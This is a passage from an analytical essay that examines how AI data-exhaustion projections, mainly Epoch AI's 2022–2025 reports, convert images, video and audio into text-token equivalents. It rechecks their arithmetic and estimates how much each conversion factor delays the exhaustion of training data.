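| Tong and colleagues | video without text | about 0 |
| Wu and colleagues | pictures, with the text held constant | about 0 |
| Liew and colleagues | web pages with images | about 0.2 |

Training on images, video and audio mainly improves a model's skills with those media. Only data that contains ordinary prose has clearly positive value beyond that. A developer short of text would gain more from transcribing speech than from training on the audio, since a model can learn from the transcript directly. The same applies to extracting the text from scanned books and other images that are mainly writing.

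These values come from small models that used at most about 4 billion parameters per token and had plenty of fresh text. No team tested a model that had run out of fresh text. A developer in that position would have to compare new media with repeated text, and after many repetitions even a media token with a slight benefit could be the better choice. The gains in spatial reasoning also suggest that media could help with particular text tasks without changing the average loss.

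Text loss is the wrong measure for a model that has to see or hear. Using a conversion factor assumes that enough text could replace the media, but no amount of training on text will enable a model to see what is on a lecturer's slide.

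## How data-exhaustion projections chose their conversion factors

The best-known projections of data exhaustion come from Epoch AI, which published *Will we run out of data?* in 2022, a revised version in June 2024, and a broader forecast of AI training in August 2024. The 2022 version kept images separate from text. The June 2024 revision valued an image or a second of video at about 30 text tokens, and the August forecast used about 22. The forecasters pieced both numbers together from tokenizer papers, a study of captions, OpenAI's charges for images and assumptions about speech, rather than from a training experiment.

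### 2022: images as a separate stock

In the 2022 version, Villalobos and colleagues measured language datasets in words and vision datasets in images. They compared image datasets only with the stock of images, so they needed no factor for converting between images and text.

They estimated the stock of images in two ways. One used a market-research forecast, from which they took 50 to 200 billion images for 2022. The other added up two kinds of material on popular platforms:

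- People shared an estimated 5 to 20 billion pictures a day on Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Facebook. Assuming that each picture was shared 5 to 15 times, this came to between 170 billion and 1 trillion different pictures a year.
- For YouTube, one second of video counted as one image, and 10 to 50% of the hours had usable pictures. This gave 120 to 620 billion images a year.

The YouTube figure doesn't quite follow from its stated input of 500 hours of uploads per minute, which gives 95 to 473 billion. The figure fits 650 hours, the midpoint between 500 and the 800 that the paper mentions as a possible current rate.

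Combining the two methods gave a median of 4.4 trillion images, about 1,450 times the size of the largest image dataset at the time. The paper prints the lower end of the interval as 8.11 trillion, which is above the median, so the intended figure is almost certainly 0.81 trillion. The projected median date for running out of images was 2039 or 2046, depending on how the team extrapolated dataset growth.

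Villalobos and colleagues included speech in the text stock. They assumed that 5 to 50% of YouTube's hours contained speech at 9,000 words an hour, which gave 130 billion to 1.3 trillion words a year. A YouTube lecture could therefore count as pictures in one stock and as words in the other. This overlap did not inflate any total because the team never added the two stocks together.

The rule that a second of video equals one image survived into both 2024 projections. The allowance for unusable footage did not.

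### June 2024: thirty tokens per image

By 2024, Villalobos and colleagues wanted to compare other media with text, and they needed a factor. For the low end, they took the estimate of about three text tokens per image from Henighan and colleagues. For the high end, they noted that image encoders often use hundreds of tokens per image, and cited Dosovitskiy and colleagues. They then took the geometric mean:

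√(3 × 300) = 30

The geometric mean is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, so 30 is ten times the low figure and a tenth of the high one. The exact meaning of "hundreds" has little effect on the result, which would be 24 using the 196 patches of a standard Vision Transformer and 55 using Chameleon's 1,024 tokens.

The larger problem is that the low figure measures what a thumbnail reveals about its caption, while the high one counts positions in a sequence. Neither source shows that an image's training value lies between the two, so the midpoint has little support as an estimate. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledged that their arguments about alternative data were mostly qualitative, and suggested scaling experiments to measure how much one kind of data helps with another.

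The number of images is also uncertain. The paper's text estimates that people take "a couple trillion" pictures a year, which would be about 600 trillion tokens over ten years at 30 tokens each. But its table of stocks lists 300 trillion tokens, which fits one trillion pictures a year. The lower rate is closer to the paper's cross-check of 100 pictures per person, or about 800 billion a year for 8 billion people.

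The estimate of 300 trillion image tokens counts all the photographs people take, including many that never leave a phone, while the estimate of 510 trillion text tokens counts only public web pages. The 2022 projection used a market-research forecast's figure of 50 to 200 billion images a year. The newer projection took a figure in the trillions from the same forecast, possibly because the earlier figure covered only pictures posted online.

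### The error in the video estimate

For video, Villalobos and colleagues again started from 500 hours of YouTube uploads per minute:

500 hours × 525,600 minutes × 3,600 seconds = 0.95 trillion seconds a year

The paper rounds the video uploaded each year to 1 trillion seconds, assumes ten years of uploads at the same rate, and counts each second as an image worth 30 tokens. That should give about 300 trillion tokens (284 trillion without rounding), but the paper states 100 trillion.

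The next step was to scale up from YouTube to the whole internet. YouTube receives 7% of internet traffic, so the team divided by 0.07 and arrived at a total on the order of one quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. The table of stocks gives a more exact 1,350 trillion, which makes it possible to work backwards:

| Tokens per second of video | YouTube, ten years | Whole internet, after dividing by 0.07 |
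|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 trillion | 1,350 trillion |
| 30 | 284 trillion | 4,050 trillion |

A factor of 10 tokens per second reproduces both published figures, so the team probably used it to calculate the video stock and later raised the factor to 30 without updating the results. With the stated factor of 30, the stock of video is 4,050 trillion tokens, three times as large as the paper reports and about eight times the text on the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues had argued that video would not significantly change their results because its stock was similar to that of web text, which is harder to defend with the larger figure.

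Dividing by traffic share is the weakest step. It implies that the rest of the internet holds 13 times as much video as YouTube, but much of the remaining traffic goes to search engines, shops and news sites. According to a footnote in the paper, it "seems hard to argue" that other platforms have more varied and useful video than YouTube. If they don't, the total should be at most about double YouTube's, or 570 trillion tokens.

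The paper also uses this method to estimate text on closed platforms, where the team could try it on four sites. Scaling up from Reddit gave 140 trillion tokens for the whole web, and scaling up from Facebook gave 3,000 trillion. The paper describes those estimates as accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

Some of the errors are in opposite directions. Restoring the 2022 assumption that only 10 to 50% of footage is usable would cut YouTube's 284 trillion tokens to between 28 and 142 trillion. The published figure of 100 trillion falls within that range.

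Villalobos and colleagues also considered that almost all the useful information in a video might be in the spoken words. People speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, which is at most 4 or 5 tokens per second. If so, 30 tokens per second is an upper bound for video, although the same number is a middle estimate for pictures.

A fixed number of tokens per second also gives implausible results for new recordings. According to the paper, manufacturers made 7 billion camera sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded continuously, they would produce 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video a year. At 30 tokens per second, that is more than 10,000 times as many tokens as the text on the indexed web, though most of the footage would be static or dark and contain little information. The team did allow for redundancy in scientific data. It calculated that astronomy and genomics data hold about 10¹⁸ tokens at face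 value, but excluded them because the data is extremely repetitive and noisy.

The conversion factors did not affect the headline forecast. The projected dates of 2026 to 2032 depend on a separate estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of public text, adjusted for quality and repetition, which excludes images and video. In their summary of the paper, Villalobos and colleagues state the factor of 30 in a note to a chart of different data stocks.

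### August 2024: a range from 2 to 290

Two months later, Epoch AI included media in the forecast itself. The question was how large a training run could be by 2030, given the limits on electricity, chips, data and the speed of communication between chips. An appendix lists the evidence for the conversion factor:

| Evidence | Text tokens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues, 32×32-pixel image | 2–4 | what a thumbnail reveals about its caption |
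| TiTok, 256×256-pixel image | 22 | capacity of a very short code |
| GPT-4o, 512×512-pixel image | 255 | OpenAI's charge to customers |
| MAGVIT-v2 image | 290 | capacity of a code for a grid of patches |
| Chameleon, 512×512-pixel image | 1,024 | positions in the model's sequence |
| Speech in one second of video | 2–13 | words spoken |

Epoch AI applied the codebook adjustment to TiTok and MAGVIT-v2 but not to Chameleon or GPT-4o, so the list mixes two kinds of token.

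Epoch AI chose a range of 2 to 290 tokens per image. It called Chameleon's 1,024 the most straightforward figure to apply but left it out because the other evidence suggested a lower number. The figures it compared come from images of different sizes and measure different things, so a low caption estimate doesn't show that Chameleon's count is too high.

The central guess of 22 is TiTok's figure. Epoch AI chose the most compact tokenizer available because it expected tokenizers to become more efficient. This is reasonable for predicting how many positions an image will occupy in a future model, but it is an odd way to measure how much text an image can replace, because every improvement in compression would make the same picture count as less text.

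The appendix relies on two arguments for video. The first assumes that speech contains 2 to 10 words per second, or 120 to 600 words per minute. The upper end is almost four times the fastest normal speech in the June paper. The lecturer in the example video says 2.5 words per second.

The second argument is based on file sizes. Epoch AI concludes that a second of video has less information than ten images, but its own figures support a much stronger conclusion, since a second of compressed video takes up only about a seventh of the space of one photograph. Dividing the central guess of 22 tokens per image by seven would give about 3 tokens per second of video, close to the rate of speech. Epoch AI still used 22 for both an image and a second of video, and also applied its upper limit of 290 to video as a deliberately generous bound.

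Epoch AI was open about the quality of the result, describing the range as "an extremely rough guess" that left significant room for disagreement.

### Why a podcast counts for more than a film

Audio got its own factor. Epoch AI noted that neural codecs can store sound at less than 1,500 bits per second, and reported this as fewer than 100 text-equivalent tokens per second. The calculation appears to be the codebook adjustment again, at 16 bits per text token:

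1,500 / 16 = 94 tokens per second

The report estimates that the internet has 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds of public audio that doesn't repeat the sound of a video or an existing text. Most of this is podcasts. One index lists 143 million episodes, which at about 40 minutes each come to about 350 billion seconds, while Spotify's 100 million songs add only 24 billion. At 94 tokens per second, the total is 47 to 94 trillion tokens, close to Epoch AI's figure of 50 to 100 trillion.

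Under these factors, the 60-second lecture counts as 1,320 tokens as a video, but its soundtrack alone, released as a podcast, would count as up to 5,600. The difference arises because Epoch AI used one of the shortest codes available for pictures and an ordinary codec setting for sound.

Counting podcasts by their words gives a much lower figure. At 3 text tokens per second, the 350 billion seconds come to about 1 trillion tokens, compared with 33 trillion by bitrate. In a note about transcription, Epoch AI multiplies 30 million podcasts by 10 minutes and 3 tokens per second and reports 2.7 billion tokens, but the correct answer is 54 billion. With the 40-minute average that it uses elsewhere, the figure would be 216 billion. Even the highest of these word-based counts is only about 0.2% of the 500 trillion tokens of web text.

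### Does 22 tokens per item triple the text stock?

Epoch AI estimated that the world has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of online video. The image figure assumes ten years of photography at 1 trillion pictures a year. The video figure is better supported. An academic study estimated that YouTube had about 14 billion videos averaging 615 seconds, or 8.6 trillion seconds in total. This is close to the 9.5 trillion seconds from ten years of uploads at 500 hours a minute.

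In August, Epoch AI reasoned that the internet's total video could not be much greater than YouTube's because YouTube already has 7% of all traffic. The June paper had used the same 7% to justify multiplying YouTube's total by 14. Its estimated stock implies 135 trillion seconds of video, 13.5 times the August figure.

With the central factor, the media stock is

20 trillion items × 22 tokens = 440 trillion tokens

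which the report rounds to 400 trillion. Its summary says that multimodal data could plausibly triple the data available for training. The central figures don't support this:

| Tokens per image or second of video | Media tokens | Text and media, relative to 500 trillion text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 trillion | 1.1 times |
| 22 | 440 trillion | 1.9 times |
| 50 | 1,000 trillion | 3 times |
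| 290 | 5,800 trillion | 12.6 times |

At 22 tokens per item, images and video nearly double the stock of text, and adding the upper estimate for audio raises the total to only 2.1 times the text. Tripling the stock would take 50 tokens per item.

One likely explanation is that Epoch AI counted the 400 trillion twice. The report says that images and video "might each contribute as much as text", which would triple the total. But 400 trillion is the sum for both, and each contributes only about 220 trillion. Double counting would also explain the report's claim that media allow training runs ten times as large. Compute grows with the square of the data, so ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times as much data. Having 1.9 times as much data allows only 3.5 times the compute.

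The tripling could also come from the simulation behind the forecast. If the simulation draws separate factors for images and video, the median of their sum is higher than the sum of their medians, because one very high draw can make the total large. If each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 80% of values between 2 and 290, the median for media is roughly 770 trillion tokens instead of 440 trillion. Text and media together would then be about 2.5 times the text alone.

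### How the range enters the simulation

The forecast uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Epoch AI describes the part about data roughly as follows:

1. For each uncertain input, the forecasters choose a low, middle and high value and fit a smooth distribution through them. The low and high values are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the input has an 80% chance of falling between them.
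2. The program draws stocks of text, images and video. It links these draws with a rank correlation of 0.7, so a large stock of one medium usually goes with large stocks of the others.
3. It combines the three stocks using the conversion factors, which Epoch AI calls estimates of transfer efficiency.
4. It adjusts for data quality, repeated training on the same data, and growth until 2030.
5. It converts the total into computation with the compute-optimal rule, C = 0.3D².

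The published list of correlations doesn't include the conversion factors, so the program apparently draws them independently of everything else. The description also leaves out audio, although the main text refers to adding up all media.

The resulting range is 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens in one passage and 450 trillion to 23,000 trillion in another. The second range must be closer to the simulation's output, since it matches the reported limits of 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. Epoch AI calls data the most uncertain of the four constraints.

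An example in the report shows how the high end could arise. It starts with 2,000 trillion text tokens and 40 trillion images and seconds of video, at 100 tokens each:

(2,000 + 4,000) trillion × 2 for growth × 0.2 for quality × 10 passes = 24,000 trillion

Media account for two thirds of the total of 24,000 trillion tokens, and the calculation treats ten passes over the same pictures as worth ten times as much as one. Later experiments contradict this assumption. Under the law fitted by Khandelwal and colleagues, repeated vision data is worth at most twice its first pass. Applying that limit reduces the media part from 16,000 trillion to 3,200 trillion tokens, and the total to 11,200 trillion.

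The term "transfer efficiency" is also misleading, because none of the evidence for the range measures transfer, which is the improvement in performance on one kind of data from training on another. Much of the spread between 2 and 290 comes from different definitions of the factor, and more data would not show which definition is correct. Drawing the factor at random nevertheless treats it as a single quantity with a true value around 22.

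The experiments on text loss allow a partial check of these factors. Tong and colleagues added 520 billion video tokens, or about 2 billion seconds at 256 tokens per second, to 520 billion text tokens. If each second of video were worth 22 text tokens, the video would have been equivalent to about 45 billion more text tokens, a 9% increase. The effect of such a small increase could easily go unnoticed, so finding almost no change in text loss doesn't rule out a factor of 22. At 290 text tokens per second, the video would have been equivalent to 590 billion tokens, more than doubling the text. That should have clearly improved text prediction, so the top of the range is much too high as a measure of media's ability to replace text.

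Epoch AI's main conclusion, that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will be feasible by 2030, hardly depends on the conversion factor. Such a run needs about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expects text to grow from 500 to 750 trillion tokens and assumes that the adjustments for quality and repetition cancel out. Media would have to supply only the remaining 70 trillion, and about 2 tokens per item would be enough.

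### Counting only the words

In May 2024, the blog Educating Silicon published an estimate of all the world's text that avoids the problem of valuing pictures. It counts video and audio only by the words that people say in them. For YouTube, the calculation is

14.7 billion videos × 615 seconds × 25% with useful speech × 140 words per minute = 5.2 trillion words

At 0.75 words per token, this is 7 trillion tokens. The table shows the three largest sources.

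| Source | Recordings | Average length | Share with useful speech | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 14.7 billion | 615 seconds | 25% | 7 trillion |
| TikTok | 250 billion | 35–40 seconds | 18% | 4.9 trillion |
| Podcasts | 100 million | 40 minutes | all | 0.75 trillion |

Radio and television archives add less than 1 trillion tokens. The total is about 13 trillion, slightly less than the 15 trillion in Llama 3's training set and under 3% of the text on the indexed web.

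The number and length of YouTube videos come from the same academic study that Epoch AI used. The share with useful speech is a judgement. The study found spoken language in the first minute of 54% of videos, but a person talking to the camera in only 18%, and the blog uses a figure between the two. Using 18% or 54% instead would give 5 or 15 trillion tokens, respectively. For TikTok, the blog applies the 18% from YouTube because it had no data on speech. It also extrapolates the number of TikTok videos from the 163 billion that users posted between July 2020 and the end of 2023.

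These uncertainties are about quantities that someone could measure by sampling more videos. They change the YouTube estimate by a factor of three, whereas the range of 2 to 290 spans a factor of 145. The YouTube estimate also agrees with the 2022 paper by Villalobos and colleagues, whose estimate of 130 billion to 1.3 trillion words a year would total 1.3 to 13 trillion words over ten years.

The transcript method gives about 0.8 text tokens per second of video when averaged over all of YouTube, including music and silent footage. The factors of 22 and 30 are about 28 and 39 times as high. Almost all of the value in the two 2024 projections therefore comes from pictures and sound other than speech, for which the evidence is weakest.

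The blog's figures also help check estimates of how much video exists. TikTok's 250 billion short clips total about 9 trillion seconds, as much as all of YouTube. The two platforms together have about 18 trillion seconds, so Epoch AI's figure of 10 trillion for the whole internet is too low. The 135 trillion implied by the June paper still looks too high, because other sites would have to hold more than six times as much video as YouTube and TikTok combined.

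A transcript count excludes visual information, so it is best read as a conservative estimate of what recordings could add to a text dataset. It doesn't measure how much data is available for training a model on visual input.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, revisited the question but did not repeat the factor of 22. It says it is unclear how to measure the equivalence between media and text. Based on existing tokenisation schemes, it suggests that media might increase the public data stock tenfold or more.

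The report gives no calculation, but the earlier stocks allow a rough estimate of its conversion factor. Going from 500 trillion tokens to 5,000 trillion requires 4,500 trillion from media. Spread over a combined 20 trillion images and seconds of video, that is 225 tokens each, ten times the previous central guess. This figure is close to the 255 and 290 in the August 2024 evidence, so the forecasters may have switched from the most compact tokenizer to more typical ones. They could also have assumed a larger stock of media.

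In the newer report, Epoch AI writes that media would extend the growth of datasets only if training on them brought commensurate improvements in valuable capabilities, a condition the earlier projections had left mostly implicit. The report presents the tenfold increase as an increase in token count and leaves open whether developers would find the extra data worth using.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of general-purpose AI for policymakers, gives even larger numbers. It estimates high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens, images at up to 1,000 trillion and video at 1,000 to 10,000 trillion, but doesn't state a conversion factor. The video figure implies 100 to 1,000 tokens per second if it refers to 10 trillion seconds of video, but only 7 to 74 if it refers to the 135 trillion seconds used in the June 2024 paper.

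The comparison also exaggerates the advantage of media because it sets quality-filtered text against what appears to be unfiltered video. The report warns that the challenge is quality and relevance, and that a single video frame has less semantic information than a paragraph. By that standard, a frame should count for less than about 125 tokens, the length of a 100-word paragraph.

Researchers who train vision models still use raw token counts. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (November 2026) equated the 40 billion image-text samples used to train the SigLIP 2 encoder with 10 trillion image tokens, or 250 per image. The count is used to compare the total computation behind different models, and raw tokens suit that purpose well. At the same rate, 10 trillion photographs would yield 2,500 trillion tokens, compared with 220 trillion at Epoch AI's rate of 22 tokens per image and 300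 trillion at the June 2024 paper's rate of 30.

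## How much the conversion factor moves the exhaustion date

The factors in these projections range from 2 to 290 text tokens per image or second of video, or up to 1,024 with Chameleon's raw count. The resulting exhaustion dates vary much less, because training datasets grow exponentially and would soon reach the size of even a much larger stock.

### Deriving the delay

Suppose that the largest training dataset has D₀ tokens today and grows by a factor of g each year, so that after t years it has D₀ × gᵗ tokens. Text runs out when this number equals the stock of text, S_text. If images and video count too, exhaustion comes when it equals the larger total, S_total. Solving both equations for t and subtracting gives

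delay = ln(S_total / S_text) / ln(g)

The starting size D₀ cancels out, so the delay doesn't depend on how large today's datasets are.

The table uses Epoch AI's stocks of 500 trillion text tokens, 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Villalobos and colleagues fitted the growth rate of 2.4 times a year to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, for example, the total is 940 trillion tokens, which delays exhaustion by ln(1.88) / ln(2.4) = 0.72 years. The fourth column gives the largest compute-optimal training run, calculated from C = 0.3D².

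| Tokens per image or second of video | Total stock, relative to text | Delay in years | Largest run (FLOP) | Largest run, relative to text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (text alone) | 1 | 0 | 7.5 × 10²⁸ | 1 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.1 | 8.7 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 |
| 22 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.7 × 10²⁹ | 3.5 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 4.8 |
| 290 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 1.2 × 10³¹ | 159 |
| 1,024 | 42 | 4.3 | 1.3 × 10³² | 1,760 |

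Doubling the conversion factor never delays exhaustion by more than 0.8 years, and multiplying it by ten never delays it by more than 2.6 years. Villalobos and colleagues estimate a median exhaustion year of 2028 for public text. A factor of 22 or 30 would move that to about 2029, and a factor of 290 would move it to about 2031.

Uncertainty about the amount of text matters as much as the conversion factor. The 95% interval for text on the indexed web, 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens, corresponds to 3.2 years of growth, slightly more than the 2.8 years between factors of 2 and 290. At 22 tokens per item, media delay exhaustion by 1.7 years if the web has 130 trillion text tokens, but by only 0.2 years if it has 2,100 trillion. The amount of video has a similar effect. With the 135 trillion seconds implied by the June 2024 paper, the same factor of 22 would give a delay of 2.3 years.

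The size of the largest run is much more sensitive to the factor, because it grows with the square of the amount of data. Raising the factor from 2 to 290 increases it 136-fold. But chip production also limits the run, and Epoch AI's highest estimate of what it will allow by 2030 is 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. At a factor of about 180, there would already be enough data for a run of that size, so a higher factor would not change what developers can train by 2030.

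These run sizes assume 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI notes that mixture-of-experts models could use up the data with a tenth of the computation or less. Overtraining a small model has a similar effect. Either would shrink all the runs in the table without changing the delays, as long as datasets still grew at the same rate.

### Newer growth rates

Epoch AI has since published two higher estimates of growth in dataset size. *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, gives a factor of 2.7 a year for frontier language models. A separate page, with a table of models up to August 2025, gives a factor of 3.7 a year for language modelling as a whole.

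The lower figure is the better choice here because exhaustion depends on the largest datasets. It also fits the entries in Epoch AI's table better. The largest 2020 dataset in the table, used for Google's mT5, had 1 trillion tokens. Qwen3's had 36 trillion in April 2025, so size grew by a factor of 2.2 a year. Starting from GPT-3's 370 billion tokens instead gives a factor of 2.5.

Compute growth provides a more recent check. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020. Under compute-optimal training, data grows with the square root of compute, or by a factor of about 2.2 per year.

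The next table gives the exhaustion dates at all four rates, assuming that the largest dataset in April 2025 was Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens and that the text stock is 500 trillion tokens.

| Growth per year | Text runs out | Text and media run out, factor 22 | Delay, factor 22 | Delay, factor 290 | Delay, factor 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (from compute) | mid-2028 | spring 2029 | 0.8 years | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
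| 2.4 | spring 2028 | early 2029 | 0.7 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 2.7 | end of 2027 | mid-2028 | 0.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 3.7 | spring 2027 | autumn 2027 | 0.5 years | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |

Replacing a rate of 2.4 with 2.7 shortens every delay by about an eighth. The rate has a larger effect on the starting date. Going from 2.4 to 3.7 brings the exhaustion of text forward by a year, which is longer than the delay that a factor of 22 adds at any of these rates.

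Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, four times as many as for Qwen3. This is more likely to be an estimate of tokens processed, including repeats, than the size of a dataset, because the table gives only 23 trillion for gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released on the same day. Treating it as the size of a dataset would change the exhaustion date a great deal. With growth of 2.7 times a year, the 500 trillion text tokens would be used up by about October 2026.

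Epoch AI writes in *AI in 2030* that if media enlarged the public stock tenfold, datasets could keep growing until 2030. Growth of 2.7 times a year also fits this date, since going from 36 trillion to 5,000 trillion tokens at that rate takes 5.0 years, until April 2030.

Growth in compute and data may well slow down. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that around 2027 they will reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense. Without longer runs, compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, and data 1.9 times. A factor of 22 would then delay exhaustion by 1.0 years, and a factor of 290 by 4.0 years. Developers could avoid this slowdown by using more chips. Growth in human-made data may also slow because, according to *AI in 2030*, developers are moving computation to reasoning training. DeepSeek's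 R1 needed only tens of millions of human-made tokens for this stage, from which it generated trillions.

### Filtering and repeated passes

The simple formula treats all data as equally usable. Developers discard much of what they collect and train on the rest more than once, so a fuller version is

delay = ln(1 + (k × M × q_m × p_m) / (S_text × q_t × p_t)) / ln(g)

Here k is the conversion factor, M is the number of images and seconds of video, q is the share of data left after filtering, and p is the value of all passes over the data relative to one pass. The subscripts m and t stand for media and text.

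For text, Epoch AI's central estimate divides the stock by 5 for quality and multiplies it by 5 for repetition, so the two cancel. Filtering can be stricter, and the filtering for FineWeb, a public dataset made from web pages, removed about 85% of the tokens. The repetition multiplier is also a judgement. Villalobos and colleagues drew on experiments that put the maximum gain between 3 and 15 times, and capped it at 5 because a gain of 15 times would take an impractical number of passes over the data.

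If q and p are the same for media as for text, they drop out of the formula. In experiments by Khandelwal and colleagues, repeated vision data was worth at most twice its first pass, which suggests that they differ. Filtering could remove a larger or smaller share of media than of text. NVIDIA pre-trained its first Cosmos models on at most a twelfth of the video it had collected, while SemDeDup removed only half of a collection of web images with little harm. The table shows the delay in years at growth of 2.4 times a year, with text treated as in Epoch AI's central estimate.

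| Tokens per item | Media treated like text | 20% kept, passes worth 2 | One twelfth kept, passes worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 22 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 290 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

With a filter as strict as NVIDIA's, a conversion factor of 22 delays exhaustion by only two months. If the filter kept half of the media, as with SemDeDup, the looser filtering would exactly offset the lower value of repetition, and the first column would apply again.

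NVIDIA's filter may be too strict for models that don't simulate the physical world, and the two-pass limit comes from small models.

### The cost of a text-equivalent token

Every token costs about the same to process, however little the model learns from it. Suppose that a second of video takes 263 tokens, as under Google's older rule, and is worth 22 text tokens. The cost of each text-equivalent token, relative to an ordinary text token, is

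263 / 22 ≈ 12

The table shows the ratio for several combinations of the two numbers. A ratio below 1 means that learning from media takes fewer resources than learning from text.

| Tokens processed per image or second | Worth 2 text tokens | Worth 22 | Worth 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (Gemini 3, video) | 35 | 3.2 | 0.24 |
| 263 (Google, older rule for video) | 132 | 12 | 0.9 |
| 1,120 (Gemini 3, still image) | 560 | 51 | 3.9 |
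| 5,400 (first Cosmos models, low resolution) | 2,700 | 245 | 19 |

Google's rates apply to finished models, but Tong and colleagues trained on video at one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, so 263 tokens per second is realistic for training too.

This cost is missing from the formula for the largest run, which counts 22 tokens for an item that takes 263 positions. Training once on all the text and media would mean processing 500 + 20 × 263 = 5,760 trillion tokens to get the benefit of 940 trillion. At 20 text-equivalent tokens per parameter, the model would have 47 trillion parameters, and the run would take

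6 × (47 × 10¹²) × (5,760 × 10¹²) = 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP

That is six times the 2.7 × 10²⁹ in the first table, for the same improvement.

If compute grows fivefold each year, developers would reach this run 1.9 years after the largest run on text alone, instead of 0.8 years. The data would last longer only because each year's additional compute would get through less of it. In practice, a developer needing that much compute would choose a larger model and fewer media tokens, so the ratio of 20 would no longer be optimal.

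When media take 12 times as much compute as text, a developer who only wants better text prediction also has options that take less. One is to repeat text, which takes the same compute per token as fresh text and is nearly as good for the first four passes. Another is to train a larger model on the same data. Epoch AI interprets the Chinchilla equation to mean that developers could move up to 3,000-fold away from the optimal balance of model size and data, toward larger models, before the gain from further scaling fell to a tenth.

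### How much media recent models have used

Developers are far from exhausting the world's images and video. The table compares amounts reported in 2025 and 2026 with Epoch AI's estimated stocks. For audio, it uses the lower stock estimate of 500 billion seconds.

| Model or collection | Reported amount | Share of estimated stock |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, text | 36 trillion tokens | 7% |
| First Cosmos models, video collected | 20 million hours | 0.7% |
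| Cosmos 3, video | 347.7 million clips | 0.2% if the clips average one minute |
| Cosmos 3, images | 767 million | 0.008% |
| Tong and colleagues, video | about 560,000 hours | 0.02% |
| Apertus 1.5, images | 1 million to 1 billion | at most 0.01% |
| Apertus 1.5, audio | 10,000 to 1 million hours | at most 0.7% |

Many developers report only token counts. Zou and colleagues compare three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The text models used 7, 18 and 36 trillion tokens, and the corresponding vision-language models used 1.4, 4.1 and 2.2 trillion, or 20%, 23% and 6% as many. ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL, which also takes video, used 3 trillion tokens. Multimodal totals can include a lot of text. In Zou and colleagues' baseline experiment, pure text made up 40% of the mixture.

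Meta's Llama 4 models were trained on a larger total, 30 trillion tokens, but Epoch AI's table doesn't split it by medium. Epoch AI found that images made up 10 to 40% of the data for earlier multimodal models, including 37% for Chameleon. If 40% of Llama 4's tokens represented images, at 256 tokens each, that would be about 47 billion images, or 0.5% of the stock.

Developers of closed models may use much more. Still, the published figures suggest that the supply of media doesn't limit how much developers use. Alibaba cut its multimodal total by almost half between two generations, which a developer short of pictures would not have done. The more likely limits are the cost of processing media, the difficulty of finding useful material, and the small benefit for text.

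### A modest extension or a practically unlimited supply

For models used mainly for language, there is a strong case for treating media as a modest extension of text. Images and video had almost no effect on text loss in the experiments, so the factor that matters for text prediction could be close to zero. If only speech is counted, Educating Silicon's 13 trillion tokens of transcripts would postpone exhaustion by 0.03 years, or 11 days. Even the central factor of 22 adds less than nine months. Epoch AI notes that media would expand the stock significantly only if developers trained on far more media than text, whereas current mixtures are mostly text.

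Tong and colleagues, from Meta and New York University, argue the opposite. They describe text as a lossy compression of reality and the visual world as an "endless stream of signal" that records geometry, physics and cause and effect. They see video as a way to teach models to predict what happens in the physical world, rather than as a substitute for missing text. General video helped with such prediction in their experiments.

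For such models, demand for video has to be compared with the stock of video, without converting either into text. NVIDIA had collected 72 billion seconds by January 2025. Epoch AI's figure for the stock of public video is 10 trillion seconds, 139 times as much. If the largest collection grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, it would reach that total around mid-2030. If compute grew by a factor of 5 a year, Tong and colleagues' exponent of 0.63 for vision data would imply that video data grows by a factor of 2.8 a year and reaches the total by the end of 2029.

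New recordings could extend the supply. Villalobos and colleagues give the example of 7 billion cameras recording continuously. In one year, these would record 20,000 times as much video as Epoch AI estimates is online, though most of it would be uneventful. If data use grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock that large would last 11 years longer.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes a position between these two. It accepts that images, audio and especially video may last longer than text, but argues that people alone may not be able to produce them fast enough. Generative AI is already speeding up production of all these media, though it is unclear how useful the output is for training new models, and repeatedly training a model on its own output can make the model worse. The paper also names simulation and learning through interaction as sources of data that developers could expand quickly with more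 computation.
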